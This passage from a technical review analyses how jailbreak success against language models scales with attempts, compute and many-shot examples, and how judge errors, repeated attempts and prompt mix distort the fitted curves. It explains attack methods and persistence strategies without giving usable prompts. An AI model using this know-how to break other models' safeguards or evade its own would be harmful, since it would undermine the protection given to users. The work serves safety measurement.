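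| Attempts | Granite, measured | Granite, predicted | HarmBench, measured | HarmBench, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The measured exponent agrees closely with the lognormal prediction under HarmBench's labels, but under Granite's it falls well short, though it keeps rising. If the survival rate starts at 37% at 100 attempts, the measured slopes bring it down to about 3.6% at 3,000 attempts. That is about halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the 2.1% given by the lognormal formula and the 6.8% given by a power law with exponent 0.50. Only about 14 of the 400 prompts would survive a typical attack of 3,000 attempts, so the last measured slope has a standard error of roughly 0.1. Chance could explain part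 of the shortfall but probably not all of it. The lognormal fits best of the three curves, but it may still include too few very hard prompts.

### Every finite benchmark ends in an exponential

In a finite set of breakable prompts, the hardest one eventually dominates the average. If the set has P prompts and the hardest has success probability p_min, the survival rate becomes approximately

(1 − p_min)^N / P,

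and the local exponent grows in proportion to N. The change happens at around 1/p_min attempts, whatever distribution the prompts came from.

On Qwen2.5 3B with Granite's labels, attempts on the hardest of the 400 prompts succeeded about 90 times in 10,000, so p, the success rate per attempt, is about 0.9%. The exponential therefore dominates after around 111 attempts. The local exponent should then be about 9 at 1,000 attempts and 90 at 10,000, and Biroli did measure a rise from about 2 to about 100. A researcher who saw only the curve could easily mistake this rise for a sudden failure of the model's defences.

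The lognormal also predicts where the change will happen. The largest of 400 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The 3B model's barriers have a mean of 3.07 and a spread of 0.55, so the largest should be about 4.6 and the change should come at about 100 attempts, close to the 111 observed. For the 7B model, the same calculation gives about 11,000 attempts.

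Adding prompts delays the change by an amount that depends on how widely their difficulty varies. With 4,000 prompts, the hardest would lie about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean difficulty. The change would move from about 100 attempts to only 150 on the 3B model, and from 11,000 to nearly 40,000 on the 7B model. If difficulty instead had a power-law tail with exponent 0.4, ten times as many prompts would delay the change about 300-fold.

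This effect also explains Biroli's worst results on new prompts. With Granite's labels on the 3B model, forecasts for the unseen half of the prompts were typically off by a factor of nearly three, because one or two prompts determined the tail of each half. Beyond that point, nobody can use a smooth curve to forecast a particular benchmark's survival rate without knowing how hard its hardest prompt is.

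### What would settle the disagreement

Halder and colleagues attribute the exponential to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training, while Biroli thinks it is consistent with the limited number of prompts. They also disagree about weaker attacks, where Halder and colleagues see a power law with a fixed exponent and Biroli sees one whose exponent drifts.

Comparing attacks with and without adversarial text on the same benchmark doesn't settle the first question. Adding the text makes every prompt easier to break, including the hardest, so p_min rises and the exponential appears after fewer attempts. A finite benchmark would produce the same contrast even if the wider population of prompts had no minimum. The difference between strong and weak models also fits both explanations, because a stronger model's hardest prompt may need more attempts than anyone made.

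Biroli's evidence has a similar weakness. He drew random subsets of his 400 prompts and found that the exponential began later in larger subsets, as his explanation predicts. But if the population did have a minimum success probability, the exponential would also begin later in larger subsets, until they were large enough to include prompts close to that minimum. He also excludes iterative attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN from his claims, and Halder and colleagues used those methods to produce the text in their experiments, so both papers could be right about the attacks they studied.

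A larger benchmark would be the best test. As researchers add prompts of the same kind, the fitted μ should settle at a positive value if there is a true minimum, but keep falling if difficulty is lognormal. In the lognormal case, ten times as many prompts would lower μ by only about a third on the 3B model, which would be easy to miss, but by a factor of about 3.5 on the 7B model. So the experiment needs a model with a wide spread of difficulty, as well as the adversarial text.

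A test that needs less compute would make many more attempts on only the hardest prompts to break. If success probability has a true minimum, the values for these prompts should stop at a common level, whereas under a lognormal they should thin out gradually. The test needs a reliable judge, because one that wrongly flags a fixed share of safe responses creates an artificial minimum. Biroli's own audit found that nearly all of Granite's recorded successes on the 20 hardest prompts were false positives.

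The explanation makes little difference for the benchmark, since the curve becomes exponential either way, but it matters for a deployed model that receives new requests every day. If there is a true minimum, a persistent attacker will break any request within a predictable number of attempts. Without one, larger collections of requests will keep including harder ones.

### Curves that level off as compute grows

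The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort when some attacks need more computation per attempt than others. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) instead measure the attacker's computation in floating-point operations. They compared attacks based on optimisation, self-refinement, sampling and genetic search, and fitted a saturating exponential to the success score of each. Prompt-based attacks tended to achieve more than optimisation-based ones with the same computation.

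A simple saturating exponential is

success = L (1 − e^(−C/τ)),

where C is the compute spent, L is the ceiling and τ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Each additional τ of compute closes 63% of the remaining gap. For repeated independent attempts, this is the curve of a set in which a share L of the prompts are all equally hard and the rest are unbreakable.

This curve can predict badly on a mixture of prompts. The Beta(0.4, 4) set has a success rate of 41% at 10 attempts and 74% at 100. A saturating exponential through those two points has a ceiling of 74%, which mostly reflects where the measurements stopped, so it predicts almost no further successes. The actual success rate is 89% at 1,000 attempts and 96% at 10,000.

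That example doesn't refute the fits by Wang and colleagues, because some of their attacks improve as they go and so don't have a fixed success probability. A saturating curve may summarise those attacks well over the measured range. But it would be unsafe to treat the curve's ceiling as a limit on what an attacker with more compute could do, unless larger attacks had confirmed it.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Risk Under Pressure* by not fitting a curve. They ran three kinds of attack on ten models, with up to ten queries per prompt, and recorded the average compute at which the success rate first reached 50%. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, this took about 23 trillion operations with ready-made templates and 400 trillion with GCG, a seventeenfold difference that a count of queries would not show.

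When an attack never reached a 50% success rate, Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the required compute as infinite, which they defined as "never reached". For instance, GCG had a success rate of 36% on Qwen3 4B after ten queries. The infinity sign is an unfortunate choice, because an eleventh query might have succeeded on many more prompts. But the recorded result covers only the budgets tested, whereas a fitted ceiling is also a prediction about larger budgets.

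### Plotting the local exponent

Plotting the slope itself makes the differences between these curves much clearer than an ordinary log-log plot does. Between N₁ and N₂ attempts, the average local exponent is

ln(S₁/S₂) / ln(N₂/N₁),

where S₁ and S₂ are the survival rates at the two points. If 37% of prompts survive 100 attempts and 12% survive 1,000, the exponent over that range is 0.49. The table lists what each curve predicts when a researcher plots this slope against N on a logarithmic axis.

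| Form of the survival curve | Local exponent at large N |
|---|---|
| Power law | Flat |
| Lognormal spread of difficulty | Rises by a similar amount with every tenfold increase |
| Power law times exponential | Flat, then rises about tenfold with every tenfold increase |
| Finite set of breakable prompts | Eventually rises about tenfold with every tenfold increase |
| Some prompts unbreakable | Falls towards zero |

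The early part of the plot can mislead, because the exponent also rises at first for curves that later become power laws, as in the Beta(0.4, 4) set. The survival rate implied by the power law that Hughes and colleagues fit to −log(ASR) also behaves this way. The law has an exponent of 0.28 when fit through the two Sonnet points, but the local exponent of the survival rate is 0.17 at 100 attempts and 0.24 at 10,000. A rise of that size is not evidence against their law. A researcher can test the law by plotting the local exponent of −log(ASR), which should be constant if the law holds.

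The right-hand end of the plot is also unreliable, but because few prompts remain. Resampling the prompts gives a rough error bar for each slope, which usually widens quickly as N grows. Biroli's check on the 7B model gives a sensible stopping point, which is when one prompt accounts for more than half of the survival rate. After that, the slope describes that prompt and not the set. A test in which most prompts survive is uninformative too. On 200 HarmBench requests, Biroli found that the lognormal, beta and power-law forecasts all came within about 10% of the survival rate under the stricter labels, because 86 or more requests never broke.

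If the slope is still changing at the last reliable point, the data don't support extending a straight line from it. The size of the change gives some idea of the possible error. In the Qwen 7B example, the predicted slope rises by about 0.5 with each tenfold increase in attempts. A straight line ignores this rise, so its forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.6 after one tenfold increase and nearly nine after two.

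The data may fit none of the curves. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the success probabilities had two peaks, as one group of prompts broke on nearly every attempt and a long tail rarely did. The researchers tried a beta fit, found that it missed the success rates they had already measured, and drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts.

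## Errors in counting attempts and successes

Fitting any of the curves discussed so far assumes that the recorded attempts and successes are correct. If the counts are wrong, a more flexible curve will only fit the errors more closely.

### False successes accumulate

Suppose that a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, independently each time. It labels all N harmless responses correctly with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false success is

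1 − (1 − f)^N.

With f = 0.1%, this is 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. An attack that never works would therefore appear to break 63% of the prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for an error rate of 1% and gets 39.5% after 50 attempts.

If the attack sometimes works and the judge catches every real success, a response goes unflagged with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Averaging over prompts gives

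measured survival = (1 − f)^N × true survival.

The first factor is close to e^(−fN), so the judge's errors add fN to the local exponent. A true power law then looks exactly like Halder and colleagues' formula, with μ equal to the judge's error rate. The table shows the effect on the Beta(0.4, 4) set when f is 0.1%.

| Attempts | True survival | Measured survival | True local exponent | Measured local exponent |
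|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 24% | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 3.9% | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 0.0002% | 0.40 | 10.4 |

A straight line through the measured values at 100 and 1,000 attempts predicts 0.6% survival at 10,000, less than a sixth of the true figure. False flags make the attack look stronger than it is, and the exaggeration grows with N. Missed successes make the model look safer than it is but cause less error. If the judge misses the same share of successes on every prompt, the exponent doesn't change.

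To keep false successes below 1% of prompts at 10,000 attempts per prompt, the judge's false-positive rate f must be no more than about one in a million. Confirming that a judge is this accurate would take about three million harmless responses with no false flags. Having people read the responses that the judge flags is much less work.

Researchers should check flagged responses most carefully on hard prompts. With a false positive rate of f = 0.1%, 91% of flags are correct on a prompt with a true success rate of p = 1%, but only 9% are correct on a prompt with p = 0.01%. The false positive rate may also rise with difficulty. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that wrongly accepted solutions were more common on harder benchmarks.

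An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much success rates can vary between judges. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and collected 100 responses to each. With one response per request, none of their three automatic judges recorded a success. With 100, a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Repeated sampling did get the model to comply with many requests, but the phrase search also counted incoherent text as success.

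Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had pointed out that when a model rewrites a program until it passes a set of tests, more samples can't lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. Hughes and colleagues cited this work as a reason to review flagged responses by hand. They also automatically rejected responses of 50 words or fewer and those that mostly repeated the request.

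Human review removes false successes, but it can also flatten the curve, as it seems to have done for Claude 3 Opus, because the attack stops once a response is falsely flagged. The best correction is to resume the attack. Otherwise, if a request's only flag was a false one at attempt 300, the fit should count that request as having resisted 300 attempts, not 10,000.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) proposes multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged, and found that four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. Flagged responses determine the success rate, though this test doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary responses, most of which are obvious refusals. In one comparison, correcting for precision moved repeated sampling from the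 most successful attack to the least successful.

Multiplying the number of flagged prompts by the judge's precision correctly estimates how many were broken only if each prompt has one flag. If half of all flags are real and errors are independent, a prompt with one flag has a 50% chance of at least one real success, and a prompt with five flags has a 97% chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt. But a judge may repeat the same mistake on the same prompt, so a person still needs to read the responses. Adding more judges is not a reliable substitute, because on some behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

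### Biroli's blind audit

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli attacked Qwen2.5 3B with 10,000 variations per prompt, then labelled 500 of the responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. He drew 100 from each of five groups, defined mainly by which judges had flagged the responses. He set aside 37 as unclear and weighted each of the rest by the size of its group.

Only 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged (70% to 86%). The next table shows how relabelling the same responses changed the fitted constants. The typical success probability is e^(−m), where m is the mean barrier.

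| Labels | Share of flags that were harmful | Mean barrier | Spread | Typical success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 14% | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
| HarmBench | 79% | 6.53 | 1.16 | 0.15% |
| Both agree | 88% | 7.56 | 1.40 | 0.05% |

The choice of judge changes the typical success probability by a factor of about 30, or 90 if both judges must agree. It also changes the spread, which controls how quickly the local exponent rises, by more than a factor of two. The fitted constants therefore depend on both the model and the judge.

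HarmBench's judge is more precise, but it misses more harmful responses. Among the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%. Biroli also found that 3 of 96 responses that neither judge flagged were harmful. That group contains 3.8 million of the 4 million responses, so a 3% rate would mean about 120,000 unflagged harmful responses, four times the number of harmful responses the judges flagged. Three responses are weak evidence, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from 1% to 9%. But if the estimate is roughly right, about 3.7% of all responses were harmful. Granite's overall rate of 4.4% would then be nearly correct only because its false flags roughly offset the harmful responses it missed.

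The errors were worst on the hardest prompts. Of 97 responses that only Granite had flagged on the 20 hardest prompts, two were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to these prompts. The exponential fall after about 111 attempts on this model therefore mostly reflects Granite's mistakes. With HarmBench's labels, the fall in Biroli's fit starts after about 20,000 attempts.

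Biroli tried to correct for false flags by replacing each p with ε + (1 − ε)p and estimating the false-flag rate ε from the data. The estimate for this model was 0.3%, and including it barely changed the mean barrier or the spread. But the audit implies that Granite wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless responses. A single ε accounts only for the error rate that all prompts share. If the judge makes more mistakes on some prompts than on others, the fit counts the extra false flags as real successes. Correcting them requires human labels on prompts of every difficulty.

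### Attempts that repeat one another

A thousand attempts that return the same response amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* found this problem in its own data. One of its attacks sent an identical prompt every time, with the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, set to zero. The 100 recorded responses were therefore effectively copies of one attempt. The combinatorial estimator still gave a success rate for 100 attempts, but that rate no longer described what an attacker could achieve. The paper then repeated the whole experiment at temperature 1.

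As a check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each prompt, taking the median across prompts, and dividing by N. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their corrected data. A low ratio may indicate an error but doesn't prove one, because a filter that blocks every request may return the same refusal each time.

A high value doesn't prove independence either, because two responses that differ by one word count as distinct. Suppose that one in ten variations of a prompt works 30% of the time and the others never work, so p averages 3%. An attacker could get 100 distinct responses in any of three ways, but the chance that all 100 fail is 5% with one response to each of 100 fresh variations, 36% with ten responses to each of ten variations, and 90% with 100 responses to a single variation.

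Counting repeated or related attempts as independent makes the model look safer than it is. If every attempt appears in ten copies, 1,000 recorded attempts include only 100 distinct ones, and a power law with exponent 0.4 gives a survival rate 2.5 times too high. If new attempts stop adding any variety, the curve flattens as though the remaining prompts were unbreakable. Copies also cluster the successes, so a beta-binomial fit overestimates the differences between prompts. Using a fresh variation for each attempt avoids these errors. If the data already contain groups of related attempts, the fit should count each group as one attempt.

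### Any success or every success

ASR@N requires only one success per prompt, whereas Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations find it harmful. For k independent attempts with a fixed success probability p, the probabilities of meeting these two criteria are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. With p = 0.5 and k = 10, they are 99.9% and 0.1%. Across the Beta(0.4, 4) set, they average 41% and 0.02% for the same k.

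The two measures also differ at large k, where the first depends on how many prompts have p near 0 and the second on how many have p near 1. An exponent fitted to one therefore does not predict the other.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so they attribute it to the judge changing its verdicts. The test used only ten prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

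Requiring a unanimous verdict reduces random false flags, but a deterministic judge can repeat the same mistake ten times. The requirement also discards real successes, because a judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. "All" is the right measure of whether a jailbreak works reliably, but "any", with human checks on the flags, is the right measure of the risk that an attacker eventually gets one harmful answer.

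### Attackers who learn from failures

If an attacker learns from failed attempts, the chance that a prompt survives N attempts becomes

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N),

where each factor depends on what the attacker has learned so far. Suppose that p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 failures. The prompt then has a 4% chance of surviving 500 attempts, compared with 61% if p had stayed at 0.1%. A forecast from blind repetition would badly understate the risk.

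Training can raise p a great deal, but the gains vary. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs in which researchers trained one model to attack another. The share of test behaviours on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from 4% to 42% in one run, from 0% to 35% in another, and from 0% to 4% in the third. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked about 13 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure, so an attacker can gain by staying close to what has worked.

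Learning doesn't always help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that several rounds of adaptation did no better than repeating the first round.

Learning is also hard to detect in the attempts curve. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested eight models on 215 scenarios, with up to five attempts at each, and found that adapting the attack added 8.3 percentage points to the success rate. Yet its published counts imply that the success rate fell from 38% on first attempts to 16% on second attempts and about 7% on each later one. The easy scenarios drop out early, which can hide improvement on the hard ones.

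Refitting data from blind attempts cannot show what an attacker who learns from earlier attempts would achieve. One correction is to run the adaptive attack separately and count each complete run as a single attempt. If every run starts afresh, the runs on a given prompt are independent and have a fixed success probability, so the earlier methods apply.

Nguyen and colleagues' data allow a rough test. They used an attack that revises its prompt after each response, and a single run succeeded on 16% of 50 requests. If runs were independent, five runs would be expected to succeed on at most 58% of requests, the rate if all requests were equally hard. The measured rate was 64%, which is within chance variation for so few requests. Each run uses several queries, so a comparison with blind repetition should be based on total queries or total computation.

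The curve for blind repetition is still useful as a lower limit on the success rate of an attacker who can learn, because that attacker can also repeat the original attack.

### The mix of prompts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often conclude that one system is safer than another by comparing success rates that aren't comparable. Fitted exponents aren't comparable either when the prompt sets differ.

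The local exponent of a benchmark with several groups of prompts is the average of the groups' exponents, weighted by the number of surviving prompts in each group. Suppose that each group follows its own power law, and that after 1,000 attempts, 5% of prompts survive in an easy group with an exponent of 1, and 40% survive in a hard group with an exponent of 0.2. The table compares two benchmarks built from these groups.

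| Mix of prompts | Survival at 1,000 | Local exponent at 1,000 | Survival at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 12% | 0.47 | 5.4% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 33% | 0.22 | 20% |

Biroli attacked Qwen2.5 3B with the same method on AdvBench and on 200 HarmBench requests. According to the HarmBench judge, the attack had still failed on 43% of the HarmBench requests after 1,950 attempts at each, while his fitted curve for AdvBench implies a failure rate of about 17%.

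Difficulty also varied across the six HarmBench request categories. Under Granite's labels, the mean barrier ranged from 2.6 to 3.8, which corresponds to typical success probabilities from about 7% down to 2%. Under the stricter labels, the differences were not statistically significant, so some of this variation may come from Granite's labeling errors.

A benchmark with too many easy prompts overstates the attacker's success, and one with too many hard prompts understates it. The correction is to fit each category separately and weight the forecasts by the mix of requests expected in deployment. This requires enough prompts in each category to estimate its left tail, but a benchmark of 200 requests in six categories has only about 33 in each. Reweighting also cannot account for kinds of request that the benchmark leaves out, and the mix can change after release because attackers choose their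 own requests.

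## Many-shot attacks: fitting probability against the number of examples

A many-shot attack is one long prompt, so there are no repeated attempts to count. The researcher varies the number of examples in the prompt (shots), n, and measures how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to the final question. The usual measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer prepared in advance, summed over its tokens (words or parts of words). This measure requires no judge, and it can reveal changes in probabilities far too small to show up in sampled responses.

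Averaging exponentials over prompts explains the power law in the number of attempts, but it doesn't explain a power law in the number of examples, because a response to a prompt with 100 examples is not the result of 100 independent trials. The evidence for a power law in the number of examples is therefore mostly that it fits the data.

### The power law with a floor

Anil and colleagues fitted

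average NLL = C n^(−α) + K.

C sets the height of the curve, α is the exponent, and K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows. The curve is a straight line on log-log axes if K = 0 and gradually flattens if K is positive.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" compared Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions about psychopathic traits, with up to about 128 shots. Most of its other tests used only Claude 2.0. For malicious requests, it sampled responses at up to 205 shots but plotted the negative log-likelihood only up to 64. The fits therefore cover at most about two orders of magnitude, and some of the curves become straight only after the first few shots.

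In an appendix, Anil and colleagues proposed a bounded power law, C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which also levels off at small n and describes the first few shots better. They also derived a power law with an exponent of 1 from a toy version of the attention mechanism in language models. But they found larger exponents in larger models, so the toy version can't be the whole explanation.

One pass through a prompt with n shots gives the NLL of all n answers in it, and Anil and colleagues deliberately used mostly the same questions at every n. This removes the noise from comparing different questions, but it also makes the errors of neighbouring points correlated, as they are on the attempts curve.

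### How the floor hides the exponent

Estimating α and K together is hard, as two invented curves show. The first, 10 n^(−0.2), has no floor, and the second, 9.3 n^(−0.34) + 2, has a floor of 2.

| Shots | NLL, no floor | NLL, floor of 2 | Probability, no floor | Probability, floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.58 | 7.80 | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 32 | 5.00 | 4.86 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 256 | 3.30 | 3.41 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
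| 1,000 | 2.51 | 2.89 | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.58 | 2.41 | 20% | 9% |

Between 4 and 256 shots, the two NLLs never differ by more than 4%. A straight line fitted to the second curve on log-log axes over that range has an exponent of 0.20 and explains 99.3% of the variance, so a researcher who assumed no floor would see little sign of a mistake. At 10,000 shots, the first curve gives more than twice the probability of the second. The first curve's probability passes 50% at about 625,000 shots, while the second's can never exceed 13.5%.

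The same ambiguity affects the real data. For Claude 2.0 on malicious requests, the plotted NLLs lie roughly between 400 and 560. If the NLL fell from 560 to 400 between 1 and 64 shots, the exponent would be 0.08 with no floor and 0.35 with a floor of 350.

### Long answers and mixed queries

An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174). Yet with 64 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to between 14% and 37% of the malicious requests, depending on the category. Both figures can be right because the NLL, which is summed over all the tokens in an answer, measures the probability of one exact wording. A model that always complied could still word its answer in an enormous number of ways. If this choice of wording added an average of 1 per token to the NLL, a 300-token answer would have an NLL of 300 even though the attack succeeded every time.

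For long answers, then, K mostly reflects how many ways the harmful answer can be worded and is a poor measure of the model's remaining resistance. K is easier to interpret for a yes/no question, because the harmful answer has only one wording.

Averaging the NLL over queries can also understate the expected success rate, because the average NLL corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities, which the hardest queries dominate. If a model gives the harmful answer to one yes/no question with probability 50% and to another with probability one in a million, the average NLL is 7.25. That corresponds to a probability of 0.07%, but the expected success rate over the two questions is 25%.

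Averaging can also make a mixture of pure power laws look like a single power law with a floor. Suppose half the queries follow 10 n^(−0.6) and the other half 10 n^(−0.1), none with a floor. The average has a local exponent of 0.35 at one shot but only 0.13 at 256, because the slowly falling queries make up most of it by then. Fitting a power law with a floor to the average at 1, 16 and 256 shots gives α = 0.41 and a floor of K = 2.26. At 10,000 shots the true average is 2.01, which is below the fitted floor.

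### Whether safety training changes the exponent

Anil and colleagues' most consequential claim is that safety training raises C but leaves α almost unchanged. If training doubles C, an attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many shots to reach the same NLL. That is 5.7 times as many for α = 0.4 and about 1,000 times for α = 0.1. Such training increases the number of shots the attack needs, perhaps beyond what the model's longest prompt can hold, but does not prevent the attack if enough shots fit.

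Anil and colleagues saw the pattern with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also trained on many-shot prompts with harmless answers, using up to ten shots in training and up to 30 in testing.

It is hard to distinguish a higher C from a higher K over such a short range. Suppose the NLL falls from 300 to 260 over the test, values typical of their plots. Multiplying the curve by 1.1 gives 330 and 286, while adding 30 everywhere gives 330 and 290. The two curves start at the same value and end just over 1% apart, but more shots can undo only the multiplication. Anil and colleagues list raising K as one of the two changes that would make a defence effective. They saw no significant shift in K, but one would be hard to detect in data like these. Even a permanent increase wouldn't prove that the model was safer, since training that only changed its style would also make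 the prepared answers less likely.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, reached a different conclusion about the exponent. (Panickssery also co-wrote the original paper.) Using up to 48 shots on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they reproduced the power law before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot prompts followed by appropriate replies. Afterwards, the NLL no longer fell with more shots on three of their four data sets and fell more slowly on the fourth.

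Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data, which included attacks that imitated the markers separating a user's messages from the model's. The number of shots may also matter. Their training prompts had up to 49 shots in one data set and 65 in the other, so a 48-shot test was within the trained range. Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as the longest in their training. Fine-tuning can flatten the curve over the range it covers, but neither experiment shows what happens at 500 shots.

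Ackerman and Panickssery made one projection, for the data set where the NLL still fell. They estimated that jailbreaks begin at an NLL of about 1.0 per token, and that the fine-tuned model would reach that level at about 256 shots. But the slope is so shallow that the projected number of shots depends almost entirely on the threshold. With altered markers, the untuned model's NLL was already slightly below 1.0 at 48 shots, and the judges still rated 99% of its responses appropriate. With that lower value as the threshold, the same slope would give a projection of about 14,000 shots.

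### Four curves and their forecasts

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compares the power law with three other forms. One is the bounded power law. Another is a logistic curve in the logarithm of n,

NLL = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K.

The last, their own proposal, treats the model as estimating which of several tasks the examples come from. With one harmful and one safe task, each shot multiplies the odds of the harmful task by a constant. If the odds start at one in a million and double with every shot, the harmful task has a probability of 0.1% after 10 shots, about 51% after 20 and 99.9% after 30.

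Arora and colleagues first tested the forms on small models trained from scratch on sequences generated by five known random processes. They measured error as the typical error in the predicted probability divided by the average observed probability. The table gives this error when they fitted the whole curve and when they fitted only the first part and forecast the rest. The last three columns are averages over five model sizes.

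| Form | Whole curve | From first 5% | From first 10% | From first 20% | From first 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

The laws fit the whole curve almost equally well, but their errors when forecasting from the first 5% of it differ by more than a factor of two. The bounded power law fits slightly better than the ordinary one but forecasts much worse, probably because a few early points can't determine its extra parameter. The contrast is larger for a more flexible version of the Bayesian law, which has one of the lowest errors on the whole curve (0.027) but the highest forecast error (0.182).

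The Bayesian law's advantage is also fragile. The power law forecasts slightly better when both are fitted to the first 10% of the points, and the choice hardly matters when they are fitted to the first half. But fitting half the curve only tests a forecast over a doubling in the number of shots, and safety forecasts usually go much further.

For real models, Arora and colleagues report only fits to whole curves, so all their evidence on extrapolation comes from the small artificial models. They tested seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

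Those averages combine very different data sets. On yes/no personality questions, the errors ranged from 0.008 to 0.11. On harmful requests from HarmBench, they ranged from 0.19 to 1.23, and for one model, Gemma 2B, the typical error was larger than the average probability being predicted. No form fits well on the harmful requests, which are closer to what a developer worries about. Arora and colleagues also discarded the last 10% of each context window (the longest prompt a model can accept) because many models' performance degraded there.

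They used the Bayesian law to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. They concluded that tuning lowers the initial probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to learn it from examples, which agrees with Anil and colleagues. But the fitted learning efficiency fell by a factor of two to four on the three personality tests and rose on HarmBench. Changes in the law's other parameters can offset a change in efficiency, much as with α and K, so these fits don't establish that only the initial probability changed.

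### Sigmoid curves

Two later papers also treat the shots as accumulating evidence, and fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the probability itself. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reproduced the many-shot curves with up to 128 shots. Their formula is

log odds = b + γ n^(1−α),

where b is the starting point and γ the strength of the evidence. A positive α makes each further shot count for less. The probability changes slowly at first, rises rapidly around 50%, and then levels off.

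A power law fitted to the early part of such a curve underestimates the risk at higher shot counts. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the harmful answer is 1.8% at 4 shots and 12% at 16. A power law in NLL through those two points predicts 32% at 64 shots, but the sigmoid reaches 88%. Once the harmful answer is likely, the curve's NLL falls as a stretched exponential, faster than any power law.

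Bigelow and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.98 between predictions and held-out data on Llama 3.1 8B. The held-out data were different strengths of activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. The researchers did not hold out the longest prompts, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the formula extrapolates to longer ones. They also chose data sets on which the models completed the transition within 128 shots, and behaviours that change more slowly might follow a different curve.

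In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, a study of models that accept images as well as text, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) use a simpler sigmoid in which every harmful example adds the same amount to the log odds. The success rate can level off below 100%, because even the harmful mode has some chance of producing a safe answer. They also clustered the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B and found that two clusters described the data better than one, three or four. This is some evidence for two modes of behaviour, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve.

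Their extended formula for repetitive examples is reasonable for short prompts but can fail for long ones. It subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar harmful examples, and the number of pairs grows roughly as n². If each example adds 0.5 to the log odds and each pair subtracts 0.01, the predicted success rate peaks at about 50 shots and then declines.

### Success rates that fall and rise again

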